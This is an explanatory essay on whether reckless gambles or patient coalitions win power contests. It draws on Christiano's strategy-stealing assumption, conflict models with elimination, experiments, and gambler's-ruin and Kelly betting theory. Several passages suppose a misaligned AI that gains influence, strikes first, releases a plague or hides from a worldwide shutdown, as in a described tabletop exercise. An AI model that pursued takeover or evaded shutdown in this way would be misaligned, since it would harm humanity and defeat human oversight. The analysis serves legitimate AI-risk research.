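# Whether one decisive gamble can end a competition before patience pays off

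## The two views: competition that continues and competition that one win ends

In a contest for power, a reckless actor accepts a high chance of its own ruin, or everyone's, for a chance of winning everything. A cautious coalition holds most of the resources and refuses such gambles. Which of them does better depends a good deal on whether one successful gamble ends the contest. If it doesn't, reckless actors tend to ruin themselves one by one while the coalition keeps what it has. If it does, the coalition may never benefit from its patience. People who study advanced AI disagree about which case applies to the two kinds of competitor they have in mind: misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, and states racing to build the most capable systems.

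One side of the disagreement starts from shares of resources. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), supposed that an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that humans would then direct at least 99% of the universe's resources, on average, towards things they like. Christiano tried to find what would have to be true for that to happen.

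### The symmetry argument

The reasoning comes from Jessica Taylor's proof in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. She imagines n players who each submit one action. Player i then receives a share sᵢ(X, A₁, …, Aₙ) of a fixed prize, where the A's are the actions and X is a fact about the world that the players may not know. No share is negative and the shares always add up to 1, which makes this a unit-sum game. The game is also symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares.

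Suppose a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, and knows the other players' policy, meaning the probabilities with which they choose their actions. Taylor proves that the coalition can guarantee itself at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever X turns out to be. For example, a coalition with 99% of the players can secure an expected share of at least 99%.

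To prove this, suppose the large coalition splits into k − 1 groups, each the size of the small one, and each group chooses its actions at random according to the small coalition's policy. The game then treats these groups and the small coalition identically, so all k of them expect the same share. Those shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the small coalition expects at most 1/k and the large one gets the rest. The groups don't need to coordinate with each other, which helps because a small conspiracy can probably spy on a large alliance more easily than the other way round.

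This guarantees a proportional share at best, and sometimes less. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that in some symmetric games a coalition of just under two-thirds of the players can get no more than half the prize. Taylor was more worried about the copying. The right way to gather resources depends on an actor's position, so a policy that works for one actor has to be translated before another can use it, and she did not think it was obvious how to do that.

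Applying this argument to the world outside the game requires a premise that Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that gains about as much. The influence has to be flexible because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run and must be able to decide later how to use it. The name comes from game theory. Christiano explained in the comments that he pictures a friendly AI finding its strategy with whatever procedure the hostile one used, rather than watching the hostile one and copying its moves.

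He thought the assumption was a plausible default, though he admitted he had no clean argument for it. His strongest example is gathering resources. If an unaligned AI has a good way to make money, an aligned AI can do exactly the same thing and send the money to a different account. A majority can also copy strategies that depend on allies, because a group with common values can form the same alliances as a group with rare values, but not the reverse.

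He then listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. The first, which he considered the most important, was alignment. If people can build clever AI systems but cannot give them human goals, then building a very clever AI advances the AI's goals and nobody else's. Another was that humans are fragile. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and humans might have no equally frightening threat to make in return, although he noted that machines could be the more vulnerable side because they depend on complicated infrastructure.

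### Recklessness

The eighth item on Christiano's list, recklessness, bears most directly on the contest between gamblers and cautious coalitions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the AI with a 1% share can take an action that has a 10% chance of killing everyone, itself included, and otherwise doubles its share. Its expected share rises from 1% to 1.8% (0.9 × 2%), while the humans' expected share falls from 99% to 88.2% (0.9 × 98%). The AI gains from the gamble, and the humans bear most of the expected loss. The humans can't protect themselves by taking the same gamble, because each one adds another chance of extinction and they have far more to lose.

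In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden sorted the eleven failures and traced this one to the unit-sum condition. When an action can destroy the prize, the shares no longer add up to 1, so Taylor's proof fails. Survival then becomes a public good. A small group has less reason than a large one to contribute to it but benefits just as much from the large group's contributions, so it can end up with more than its proportional share by shirking.

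Christiano did not think this was a big deal. His reason was that it seems much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. On that view, a careless actor adds rather little to the danger already posed by anyone who wants extinction.

That is a reasonable answer to the numbers above, where the gambler dies along with everyone else if things go wrong. It is a weaker answer to a gambler who tries to remove its rivals and survive. Such a gambler can take the prize by killing others, so it benefits if deliberate killing is easy. Wei Dai, a frequent critic in the comments, raised a similar point when he asked why the list did not include trying to kill everyone as a separate concern. He wrote that some humans want extinction, for instance to end suffering, and could build AI systems with that aim. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage,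 and that the case might deserve separate treatment from recklessness and fragility.

### The premise about elimination

The exchange with Dai assumes that no side eliminates another before the shares settle, which the 99% argument does not establish. Elimination here means a victory after which the loser cannot contest anything. Christiano allowed for it in a parenthesis, writing that human decisions mostly affect the long-run outcome by changing the weight that different preferences carry, "(or by causing extinction)". The 99% calculation deals with these weights, but it is of little use for analyzing a contest in which one side's weight suddenly drops to zero.

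Elimination does not by itself break the symmetry argument. Suppose that all hundred groups, one AI and 99 human, launch the same all-or-nothing attack at once, and exactly one survives and takes everything. By symmetry, each group has a 1% chance of winning, so humans still keep 99% in expectation, as Taylor proved. But that now means a 99% chance that one human group survives and the other 98 are destroyed, and a 1% chance that humans get nothing. An expected share of 99% is reassuring only if something averages out the outcomes, as a long series of smaller contests would.

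Timing and willingness to attack are more serious problems for Taylor's model. In Taylor's game, each player submits one action and the shares are then determined, so no player can strike while the others are still deciding. In the real world, that may be possible. A cautious coalition also, by definition, declines to launch attacks of this kind. If the AI attacks and the humans do not, its chance of taking everything is the chance that the attack works. Whether it began with 1% or 10% matters only to the extent that the attack needs resources.

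Christiano claims that if an AI could win with a first strike (an attack meant to disable rivals before they can respond), a comparable human group could have found and used the same strategy in the first place. His claim therefore doesn't depend on the victim copying the strike afterward, when it would be too late. A better objection is that humans may be unable or unwilling to strike first. They may not know that the AI is hostile, or they may not know where it is running and so have no target. Or they may know all this and still refuse, because the attack would kill a great many people.

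### How far readers accept the assumption

Christiano's defenders reply that a majority need not settle for a proportional share. In Rohin Shah's summary, posted under the original essay, humans with 99% could in practice do better than the proof guarantees, for example by coordinating to shut down any unaligned AI. Shah thought that if people had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and were not fighting among themselves, they would probably keep at least 99%. But he was puzzled about how the world would get there, because he worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment, deploy the systems anyway, and lose most of the resources to them.

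Others would drop the assumption, or at least not start from it. Dai wrote that it seemed unjustified to treat success as the default without a detailed account of how strategy-stealing would work. He compared the human position to a chess game against a superhuman opponent, where the weaker player may know that the other side is getting the better squares, but knowing this does not help. A poll attached to the post asked how likely it was that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. The 23 answers range from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%, and only four are above 50%. The respondents were self-selected users of one forum, so the poll is a poor guide to expert opinion in general, but it suggests that many people who know the argument well do not believe its premise.

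*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, describes a tabletop exercise in Washington that illustrates the sceptics' case. AI experts and current or former officials played through a scenario modelled on *AI 2027*, a published story of rapid AI progress. When the AI went openly rogue, the players unplugged all the servers worldwide. They still lost, because a proper lockdown took months and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players agreed at the end that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else.

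This is thin evidence, because the result rests on the players' own judgement at the end of a game. The AI's first move failed and the contest continued, but continuing unexpectedly did not favour the cautious side, because the failure had not set the AI back enough. The players had also switched off every other AI that might have competed with it. For reckless actors to lose in the long run, a failed gamble has to set them back, and there has to be someone left who can make that happen.

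### Two pictures of the same contest

On the first view, competition continues. It resembles a repeated game, in which the same players meet round after round and can reward or punish each other's past conduct. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, model how promises and punishments that depend on past behaviour deter a group from breaking away from an arrangement. Suppose an AI system copies itself onto outside servers and tries to seize a power company. Engineers notice, delete the copies and close the security hole it used. Next year the humans still have their 99%, they know more than they did, and other AI systems have seen what happened. Each new attempt would face a better-prepared opponent, and the AI system may not get another.

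On the other view, one win ends the competition. A competitor wins by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals if it chooses. Suppose that the same AI waits, says nothing, and then releases a plague that kills nearly everyone while its own machines keep running. The 99% cannot punish it afterward. The humans' larger resources, better reputation and willingness to wait would have helped them only in later rounds. A state could reach the same position if its AI let it disable its rivals' weapons in one operation and keep them disabled.

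Both views are coherent, and formal models of conflict include both. Patience makes peace more likely in models where competition continues, and war more likely in models where one win ends it. Neither view is true by definition. Someone who expects competition to continue has to explain why no available attack would remove everyone who could respond. Someone who expects one win to end it has to show that an actor starting with little could carry out such an attack, and that its success would last. The actor's estimate of its own chances also matters, because a misaligned AI that doubts its plan may prefer to wait.

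Which view fits a given contest depends mostly on three features. The first is whether an initial attack could disarm every rival at once or would leave some with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate severely after absorbing a first strike. The second is speed, because a lead that grows faster than rivals can notice and respond to it may become decisive even without any fighting. The third is how long a victor can hold uncontested control. If that control is likely to lapse after ten or twenty years, the losers who survive can contest it again, so a patient coalition has a reason to wait.

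## How patience supports peace when losers survive and war when they do not

Models of conflict represent patience with the discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives the next round relative to this one. A player with δ = 0.5 values a prize of 1 in every round, forever, at 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2 of today's prizes, while a player with δ = 0.9 values the same stream at 10. A patient player therefore has more to lose from a rival's lasting hostility, which is a reason to keep the peace, but also more to gain from a future without rivals, which is a reason to fight if fighting can bring that future about.

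Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work*, built a two-country model in which both reasons operate.

### A contest the loser can rejoin

In every round, the two countries contest a resource worth R. Each chooses its spending, g, on arms that last only for that round. After seeing each other's arms, they choose whether to settle or fight. If they settle, they divide the resource in proportion to their arms, or equally if neither has any. If they fight, each country's chance of winning is its share of the total arms, and only a fraction θ of the resource survives.

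Suppose first that the two countries meet only once. If they settle, country 1 ends up with g₁R/(g₁ + g₂) − g₁. It gains from buying more arms until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its share of the resource, which happens when g₂R/(g₁ + g₂)² = 1. The countries are identical, so both spend the same amount, g = R/4. Each gets half the resource, spends a quarter of it on arms, and is left with R/4. Both would do better with no arms and R/2 each, but if one country disarmed, the other could take everything with a token force, so neither disarms.

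Now suppose the same contest repeats without end, and the countries agree to disarm and share equally. If either ever arms, both go back to spending R/4 in every later round. A country that keeps the agreement receives R/2 each round. A country that breaks it receives the whole of R once and R/4 in each round after that. Expressed as averages per round, keeping the agreement is at least as good when

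R/2 ≥ (1 − δ)R + δR/4.

This simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. Countries at least this patient can remain unarmed indefinitely, because the threat of permanent hostility outweighs the gain from a single round.

The result is an instance of the folk theorem for repeated games. Roughly, if the same players keep meeting and care enough about the future, the threat of punishment can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. Patience makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because spending R/4 on arms in every round is still an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own) however patient the countries are.

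Less patient countries can still partly cooperate. At δ = 0.5, Caro-Burnett and colleagues' formula gives an armed peace in which each side spends only 1/36 of the resource on arms, compared with a quarter in the single meeting. Changing stakes make peace somewhat harder, because the temptation to cheat is greatest when the resource is most valuable. If the resource is worth twice as much in half the rounds, at random, the countries need a δ of about 0.73 to stay disarmed throughout. Between those extremes, they arm when the stakes are high and disarm when the stakes fall, without fighting.

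### A contest that one victory can end

Elimination enters the model as an occasional opportunity. In some rounds, chance allows whoever wins a fight to pay an extra cost X and remove the loser from the contest. Take the case where removal is permanent. The victor then collects R in every later round and never needs arms again. Winning such a fight is worth

W = θR − X + δR/(1 − δ).

The first term is what survives the fighting, X is the amount given up to eliminate the loser, and the last term is the present value of holding the resource alone from the next round on. A country that expects to fight faces the same choice as in the single meeting, but now competes for W. Each side therefore spends W/4 on arms and can expect to gain W/4.

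Caro-Burnett and colleagues compare elimination to an investment project, because the cost comes once and the returns come in every later round. They conclude that as soon as W is positive, the countries fight at the first opportunity in any equilibrium. If R = 1 and θ = 0.5, countries need a δ of about 0.67 to sustain disarmed peace. When X = 5, W becomes positive at δ = 0.82, so on their account disarmed peace holds only for δ between 0.67 and 0.82. When X = 2, W becomes positive at δ = 0.6, so disarmed peace never holds. In general, disarmed peace is possible only if X is above (2 + θ)R, which is 2.5 with these numbers.

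That conclusion seems too strong. A country living in disarmed peace would compare W with what the peace is worth, which is R/(2(1 − δ)), and not with zero. It can be certain of winning, because its rival has no arms, and still prefer to leave the rival alone. The figures for R = 1 and θ = 0.5 are:

| δ | Value of sharing equally for ever | Value of eliminating a disarmed rival, X = 5 | Value of eliminating a disarmed rival, X = 2 |
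|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.67 | −2.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.85 | 3.33 | 1.17 | 4.17 |
| 0.95 | 10.00 | 14.50 | 17.50 |

At δ = 0.85 and X = 5, for example, W is positive, yet a strike would leave the attacker with just over a third of what it would have had by sharing. On this comparison, striking is better than sharing only once δ exceeds 0.91 for X = 5, or 0.80 for X = 2. Disarmed peace is then possible for δ between 0.67 and 0.91 when X = 5, and between 0.67 and 0.80 when X = 2, as long as the punishment for arming is no milder than before. It becomes impossible at every level of patience only when X falls to (½ + θ)R, which here is a single round's prize. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its proofs do not include this comparison for intermediate values of δ.

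A positive W still matters because it can make war self-fulfilling. With the same δ = 0.85 and X = 5, if each country expects the other to arm and refuse a settlement, each does best to arm as well. Each then spends 0.29 and expects to end up with 0.29, far below the 3.33 that sharing would bring. So for a range of patience levels, both peace and war can sustain themselves, and the countries' expectations of each other determine which one happens.

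The correction does not remove the reversal. As δ approaches 1, holding the resource alone becomes worth about twice as much as sharing it, and X becomes negligible compared with either. Caro-Burnett and colleagues prove that, for any finite X, sufficiently patient countries fight whenever they have the chance to eliminate each other. They also show that this is very wasteful. At δ = 0.95 and X = 2, each country would spend about 4.4 on arms in a single round, more than four times what the resource yields in that round. Even in the limit of perfect patience, the two countries together lose half the value that peaceful sharing would give them.

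Until elimination becomes possible, the countries can still keep their arms below R/4 because the next round may be an ordinary one. An observer could watch them cooperate for years and learn little about what they will do once elimination is possible. If the loser eventually recovers, however, patient countries can again sustain disarmed peace under some conditions.

### Earlier models of the reversal

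Economists and political scientists had found the same effect in other models well before this. Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, studied two states that repeatedly divide their resources between arms and consumption and decide whether to attack. He established conditions under which neither attacks. According to McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, his was the first dynamic model to contain this effect. However, his states could not buy each other off within a round, so it is unclear whether patience or the inability to bargain caused the wars.

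Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found that waste rises with how much the players value the future, how fast their resources grow, how much they start with, and how effective conflict is. Their model did not allow settlement. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) made the argument explicit in a two-period model in which conflict occurs even though neither side misjudges the other. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, extended it to an infinite horizon and let elimination take several battles instead of one.

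McBride and Skaperdas's 2009 model explains most simply why patient players who are able to bargain might fight anyway. Two rivals each spend g on arms in every round, whether or not they fight, because neither can trust a promise to disarm. If they fight, they destroy (1 − θ)R once, and the winner then holds the prize without needing arms. If they settle, they destroy nothing but go on paying 2g between them for ever. Fighting leaves them better off in total when the arms it saves are worth more than the damage it does:

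2gδ/(1 − δ) > (1 − θ)R.

They fight when δ is above (1 − θ)R/(2g + (1 − θ)R). No division of the prize can prevent this, because there is less in total to divide under peace than under war.

In the disarmed peace above, peace cost nothing, and a country attacked to take its rival's half. Here the two sides are in something like a cold war, and both may find it cheaper on average to fight now than to keep arming. The effect is stronger when the players choose their own arms, because patience raises the value of winning and therefore the spending needed to stay safe. With θ = 0.5, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles what each side spends. In the basic version of that model, with no charge for elimination, settlement fails once δ passes about 0.44.

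The figure of 0.44 depends on the players' strategies responding to the current situation and not to past conduct, so players cannot threaten permanent hostility. McBride and Skaperdas acknowledge that if peaceful arrangements based on such threats exist, they probably exist alongside the warlike outcome for some values of δ. They would expect war in those cases because the strategies that produce it are simpler. That is a judgement about how people choose between equilibria, and the model does not settle it. They can fairly claim that one can no longer presume that a longer future favours peace.

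McBride and Skaperdas illustrate their argument with wars. Civil wars since 1945 have lasted more than seven years on average, by which time both sides should have a fair idea of each other's strength and of the cost of continuing. In the Second World War, the Allies pressed for total defeat when Japan was seeking terms, which McBride and Skaperdas attribute partly to a wish to prevent the kind of comeback Germany had made after 1918. These examples fit the argument but don't test it, because long wars and demands for total victory have other possible causes.

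### Two experiments with opposite results

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In each match, two people competed for a prize of 100 per round. Both paid an arming cost of 30, which the instructions called a standard fee. Each person chose "split" or "flip". If both chose to split, each received 50 − 30 = 20 in that round and every later one. If either chose to flip, a computer picked a winner at even odds and the flip destroyed 30 of the prize. The winner received 100 − 30 − 30 = 40 in the first round and 100 in every later round, while the loser paid 30 and then got nothing.

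After each round, the match continued with a probability δ of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which the players knew in advance. Splitting is worth 20/(1 − δ) on average. Flipping is worth ½[100/(1 − δ) − 30] − 30, since each player has an even chance of winning the whole stream less the damage, and pays for arms once. The two are equal at δ = 1/3, which matches the formula above with 2g = 60 and (1 − θ)R = 30.

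| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from flipping | Choices to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Each row is based on 384 choices. The share choosing conflict more than doubled once the chance of another round passed the predicted switching point, an increase far too large to be due to chance. Settlement fell even more sharply, from about half of pairs to fewer than one in ten, because either person could prevent it by choosing to flip.

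Other parts of the data fit less well. Raising the chance of continuing from 0.5 to 0.75 increased the average gain from flipping from 15 points to 75, but the share who flipped barely changed. It rose in the session where the chance of continuing only went up, and stayed flat or fell slightly in the other two. About a third of choices were still to split when flipping was worth nearly twice as much, which could reflect dislike of risk or a preference for equal shares. Over a quarter were to flip when there was no chance of continuing and flipping earned 15 points less on average. Of the 72 people, 39 flipped more often at both positive probabilities than at zero, as predicted.

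The experiment also tested a limited kind of conflict, a coin flip with even odds that neither player could improve. At 0.5 and 0.75, a flip raised the expected earnings of both players, including the one who hadn't asked for it. Participants were choosing a lottery that paid more on average than a costly peace, rather than attacking someone to take a share that had been safe. A decision to split also bound both players for the rest of the match, so they never had to build trust or punish its abuse. The experiment supports the claim that people will gamble to end a costly rivalry when they expect a long future. It is weaker evidence on whether they would break a peace that was working well.

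McBride and Skaperdas chose their three continuation probabilities to match those in Dal Bó's earlier experiment, reported in *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* (2002, published in a journal in 2005). They also used his method of pairing people, in which nobody meets the same partner in two matches. His 390 participants, also UCLA students, played a prisoner's dilemma, choosing in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In this game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Nobody could be eliminated, so a player who defected still had to face the same partner in the next round if there was one.

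In Dal Bó's experiment, people cooperated more when another round was more likely. Excluding the first three matches, when they were still learning, they cooperated in just over 9% of choices when there was no further round, 27% when the chance of one was 0.5, and 37% when it was 0.75. To test whether this was because the games were longer or because they had no known end, Dal Bó also ran sessions with a fixed number of rounds, equal to the average length of the open-ended matches. People cooperated in 21% of choices in games of exactly four rounds, compared with 37% in open-ended games that averaged four. In the last of the four rounds, when people knew no more would follow, cooperation fell to about 11%, close to its level in single meetings.

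Payoffs also mattered, as the theory predicts. In one version, two cooperators earned 75 each, two defectors earned 45 each, and a lone defector earned 100. With a 0.5 chance of continuing, cooperating throughout has an expected total of 150, while defecting and then facing a partner who always defects has an expected total of 100 + 45 = 145. In the other version, cooperators earned 65 and defectors 35, so the totals were 130 for cooperating and 135 for defecting. Both players cooperated in about 19% of cases in the first version, where cooperation could sustain itself, and in about 3% in the second, where it could not.

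Together, the two experiments are reasonable evidence that people respond to the future in opposite ways depending on whether losers survive. They don't cleanly test the effect of elimination, because the games also differ in whether peace carries a running cost and whether people can change their minds. A better test would vary only whether the loser could return. The effect in Dal Bó's data is also modest. Even at a continuation probability of 0.75, people defected in more than 60% of choices, so cooperation is possible when losers survive, but it isn't the usual outcome.

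### What changes when the assumptions change

These models have only two players, but patience can also lead to war among more, even though a third player might be expected to restrain the others. Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, studied a market with any number of firms, each of which can go bankrupt and never return. Each firm's financial strength varies over time and is visible to all, and a stronger firm is more likely to survive a price war. He proved that, under certain conditions, sufficiently patient firms start a price war almost at once and continue until at most one is left.

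The same reasoning applies to more than two firms. A firm can wait until it is strong, start a price war and expect the monopoly profit multiplied by its chance of surviving. When every firm can do that, and the expected gain is more than an equal share of what they could earn together, there isn't enough profit to satisfy them all. Weak firms would promise a strong one a larger share in the future, but they would no longer want to pay once they became strong. The strong firm knows this, so it attacks while it has the advantage, whereas a cautious coalition does the opposite. One of Wiseman's examples is the steamboat trade between New Jersey and Manhattan in the 1820s, where Cornelius Vanderbilt's Union Line at one point cut its fare to zero and included a free dinner, and its poorer rival collapsed.

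Wiseman's conditions for war also indicate when having more players does help keep the peace. First, new firms must be unable to enter. If they can, an incumbent may have a reason to keep its rivals alive, since a newcomer might risk a price war against one firm but not against several. Groups of firms can also turn on a newcomer together, as British shipping cartels did around 1900. Second, it must be possible to eliminate rivals. This was not possible in the American railway cartel of the 1880s, because courts relieved bankrupt railways of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to win business. Third, the survivor must be able to take over what the losers had. In one of Wiseman's examples, two firms serve different halves of a market and together earn twice what either could earn alone, so neither gains anything by ruining the other.

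Caro-Burnett and colleagues leave any advantage from unexpected aggression out of their model, and each country sees the other's arms before anyone fights. Surprise would matter little to a disarmed peace, because an attacker with a token force already wins for certain. It would matter much more to an armed peace, which depends on both sides expecting a fair fight. In McBride and Skaperdas's example, at a continuation chance of 0.25, below their switching point, settling is worth 26.7 points and an even fight 21.7, so the players should settle. If surprise raises the attacker's odds to 60%, the fight is worth 32 to the attacker, who should strike. Even at a continuation chance of zero, odds above 71% would be enough. In a model with bargaining, a rival could offer a visibly stronger player more to keep the peace, but a player whose advantage depends on secrecy cannot reveal it to get a better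 offer.

The models also deliberately assume that both sides know the odds, because their purpose is to explain war without mistakes. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, describes two broad explanations for why bargaining breaks down. The sides may have private information, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. The elimination models concern commitment. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, argues that the same kind of commitment problem lies behind revolutions and civil wars as well as wars between states.

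In practice both problems can occur at once. If each of the players above wrongly believed it had a 60% chance of winning, both would prefer to fight even though settling was worth more to them on average. A player can also underestimate its chances and wait when, by the formula, it should attack. In a contest without precedent, its estimate could be badly wrong in either direction.

McBride and Skaperdas's model depends most on the last assumption, that nobody can enforce an agreement on arms. If the rivals could bind themselves to spend nothing on arms, the left side of the model's inequality would be zero and they would gain nothing by fighting. In their experiment, without the fee of 30, splitting would beat flipping by 15 points at every continuation probability. In the model of Caro-Burnett and colleagues, the countries can already disarm by mutual consent, but one might secretly rearm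 when it gets a chance to eliminate the other. Verifying that both are currently disarmed would therefore not be enough, and an enforceable agreement would have to stop a cheating country before it won.

McBride and Skaperdas think that trust based on repeated play may be too hard to achieve in many political settings, and that independent courts and other third parties may have to enforce agreements. These institutions are expensive and take time to build, but McBride and Skaperdas expect players who value the future more to invest more in them. Patience could therefore still lead to peace, provided the institutions are working before anyone gets the chance to eliminate a rival.

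## The odds when gambles are repeated and when there are many gamblers

An actor that wants everything can stake all it has on one attempt or enter a long series of small contests. If the odds in each contest are slightly against it, the single attempt gives it a much better chance of winning everything. Its opponent would therefore prefer the long series.

### One large bet or many small ones

In a 1965 book on gambling, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who wins the amount staked with probability p and otherwise loses it. The gambler stops on reaching a fixed target or running out of money. Dubins and Savage proved that when p is one half or less, no strategy has a better chance of reaching the target than bold play, which means staking everything on each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

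A bet on red at an American roulette table wins with probability 18/38. Suppose a gambler has 100 and wants 200. Bold play stakes all 100 on a single bet and succeeds 47% of the time. If the gambler bets 1 at a time, the chance of success is (r¹⁰⁰ − 1)/(r²⁰⁰ − 1), where r is the chance of losing a bet divided by the chance of winning it, here 10/9. That comes to about one in 37,650.

In *Gambler's Ruin*, Lehman, Leighton and Meyer compare the expected loss from repeated bets with the typical swing from luck. A bet of 1 loses 1/19 on average, so the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the typical swing grows only with the square root of that number. After 361 bets, both are about 19. After 10,000 bets, the expected loss is 526 and the typical swing is 100. A gambler who bets 1 at a time has less than one chance in 37,648 of ever being 100 ahead, even starting with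 billions.

The house's chances are the reverse of the gambler's. If the house also has 100, the results for the two sides are:

| Size of each bet | Gambler's chance of winning everything (18/38 per bet) | House's chance of winning everything (20/38 per bet) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| 25 | 39.6% | 60.4% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 74.1% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 99.997% |

The house has a small advantage in any one bet and needs many bets to turn that into near certainty. It can get them by limiting the size of each bet. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* reports that bold play remains the best strategy when the limit is a whole-number fraction of the target (a half, a third and so on), but not always under other limits. All the limits in the table are of this kind, so the middle column shows the gambler's best possible chance. A limit of 10 cuts it from 47% to 26%.

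Bold play helps when the odds are poor, but a small fortune alone is no reason to use it. At even odds the strategy makes no difference, and a player with 1% of the money has a 1% chance of winning it all, which matches the proportional share in Taylor's proof. A player who has a 20/38 chance of winning each bet and starts with 1 unit out of 100 wins everything 10% of the time by betting one unit at a time, and 65% of the time by betting a tenth of a unit. So a small actor should also be patient if it usually wins small contests, and look for one big contest if it usually loses them.

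Such an actor may not look bold at first. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must*, named after Dubins and Savage's book, shows that bold play is only one of infinitely many optimal strategies. A gambler with five-eighths of the target could make the bold bet of three-eighths, or could bet one-eighth, move to either three-quarters or one-half, and stake everything if it ever falls to one-half. With an 18/38 chance of winning each bet, both plans succeed 59% of the time, so an observer cannot infer from a modest first bet that the gambler has ruled out a desperate one later.

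The preference for risk when behind also appears outside casinos. In Rtischev's sailing example, a competitor who is behind may choose a different course from the leader's, even if they expect it to be slower. Following the leader would keep the gap the same, but finding different wind might close it.

### When the stronger side can refuse a large bet

A casino accepts any stake within its limits, but a rival might not. Pontiggia (2005), in *Two-Person Red-and-Black with Bet-Dependent Win Probabilities*, studied a game between two players who hold M units in total. In each round, both bid at least one unit without seeing the other's bid, and the winner takes the loser's bid. If the weaker player bids a and the stronger bids b, the weaker wins with probability w × a/(a + b), where w is a handicap below 1.

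In the only equilibrium, the weaker player stakes everything in every round and the stronger player bids one unit. The weaker player is likely to win any given round, but each win gains it only one unit and a single loss ruins it. Starting with x of the M units, it has to win M − x rounds in a row, which it does with probability (x/M) × w^(M − x). With w = 0.9, that is about 30% if it starts with 5 units out of 10. If it starts with 100 out of 200, its chance is about one in 75,000, compared with 45% if both sides staked everything in a single round.

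Pontiggia also notes a simpler version in which the players' bids don't affect the odds in each round. A larger bid then only increases what a player can lose, so both players bidding one unit is an equilibrium, however poor one player's odds are.

Boldness therefore helps the weaker side only if it can make the stronger side risk a great deal at once. A company defending a market can often avoid that by giving up a product line or a region and competing elsewhere, but in a first strike the attacker decides how much the victim stands to lose.

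### Why cautious bettors usually end up richer

Suppose now that the odds are favourable and there is no target. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked how much of a fortune a gambler should stake on each of a long series of such bets. If the gambler stakes a fraction f each time at even stakes, the long-run growth rate of the fortune is

G = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

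This is highest when f = 2p − 1, so at p = 0.6 the gambler should stake 20%. Staking more raises the average outcome but makes the typical one worse, as these figures for 100 bets show. The gambler starts with 1, and the typical run has 60 wins and 40 losses.

| Fraction staked each time | Average fortune after 100 bets | Fortune after a typical run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 13,800 | 0.03 |
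| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

The gambler who stakes everything has the highest average only because of a tiny chance of winning 100 times in a row. Kelly showed that if the game never ends, a gambler who stakes the growth-maximising fraction will eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead, with probability one. His proof does not cover rivals who vary their fraction with time or past results. When the odds are even or worse, the best fraction is zero, so the roulette player above should not bet.

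*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews how far the idea carries over to markets, where the odds depend on prices and prices depend on what everyone else buys. It includes Blume and Easley's 1992 result that if one trader's share of total wealth has a higher expected growth rate than every other trader's, that trader ends up with all the wealth. A trader who saves at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else, and divides the savings among assets according to the true probabilities, has the highest rate.

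For example, suppose one asset pays out only in wet years, which are 60% of years, and another only in dry years. The careful trader divides its wealth 60/40 and the reckless one 90/10, and both reinvest everything. Each wet year multiplies the reckless trader's wealth, relative to the careful one's, by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Each dry year multiplies it by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The reckless trader's relative wealth rises in most years, but over ten typical years, six wet and four dry, it falls to about 4% of its starting level. If the careful trader began with 1% of their combined wealth, it would typically have 18% after ten years, 84% after twenty and 99% after thirty.

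Later research has narrowed this conclusion, and markets do not reward caution in itself. Blume and Easley report that in bounded economies where traders can insure against every event, survival depends on how patient traders are and how accurate their beliefs are, not on their attitudes to risk. Where insurance is incomplete, traders with correct beliefs can disappear because they save less than over-optimistic ones. They also cite a 1991 model by De Long and colleagues in which overconfident traders come to dominate, although prices in that model do not respond to their trades. The more defensible claim is that people who bet on misjudged odds tend to lose their share to those who judge the odds correctly and save as much.

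### Why the growth argument needs many rounds and no final prize

Kelly acknowledged that if play stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. The typical result prevails only over many rounds. In the market example, the reckless trader has a 60% chance of being further ahead after one year.

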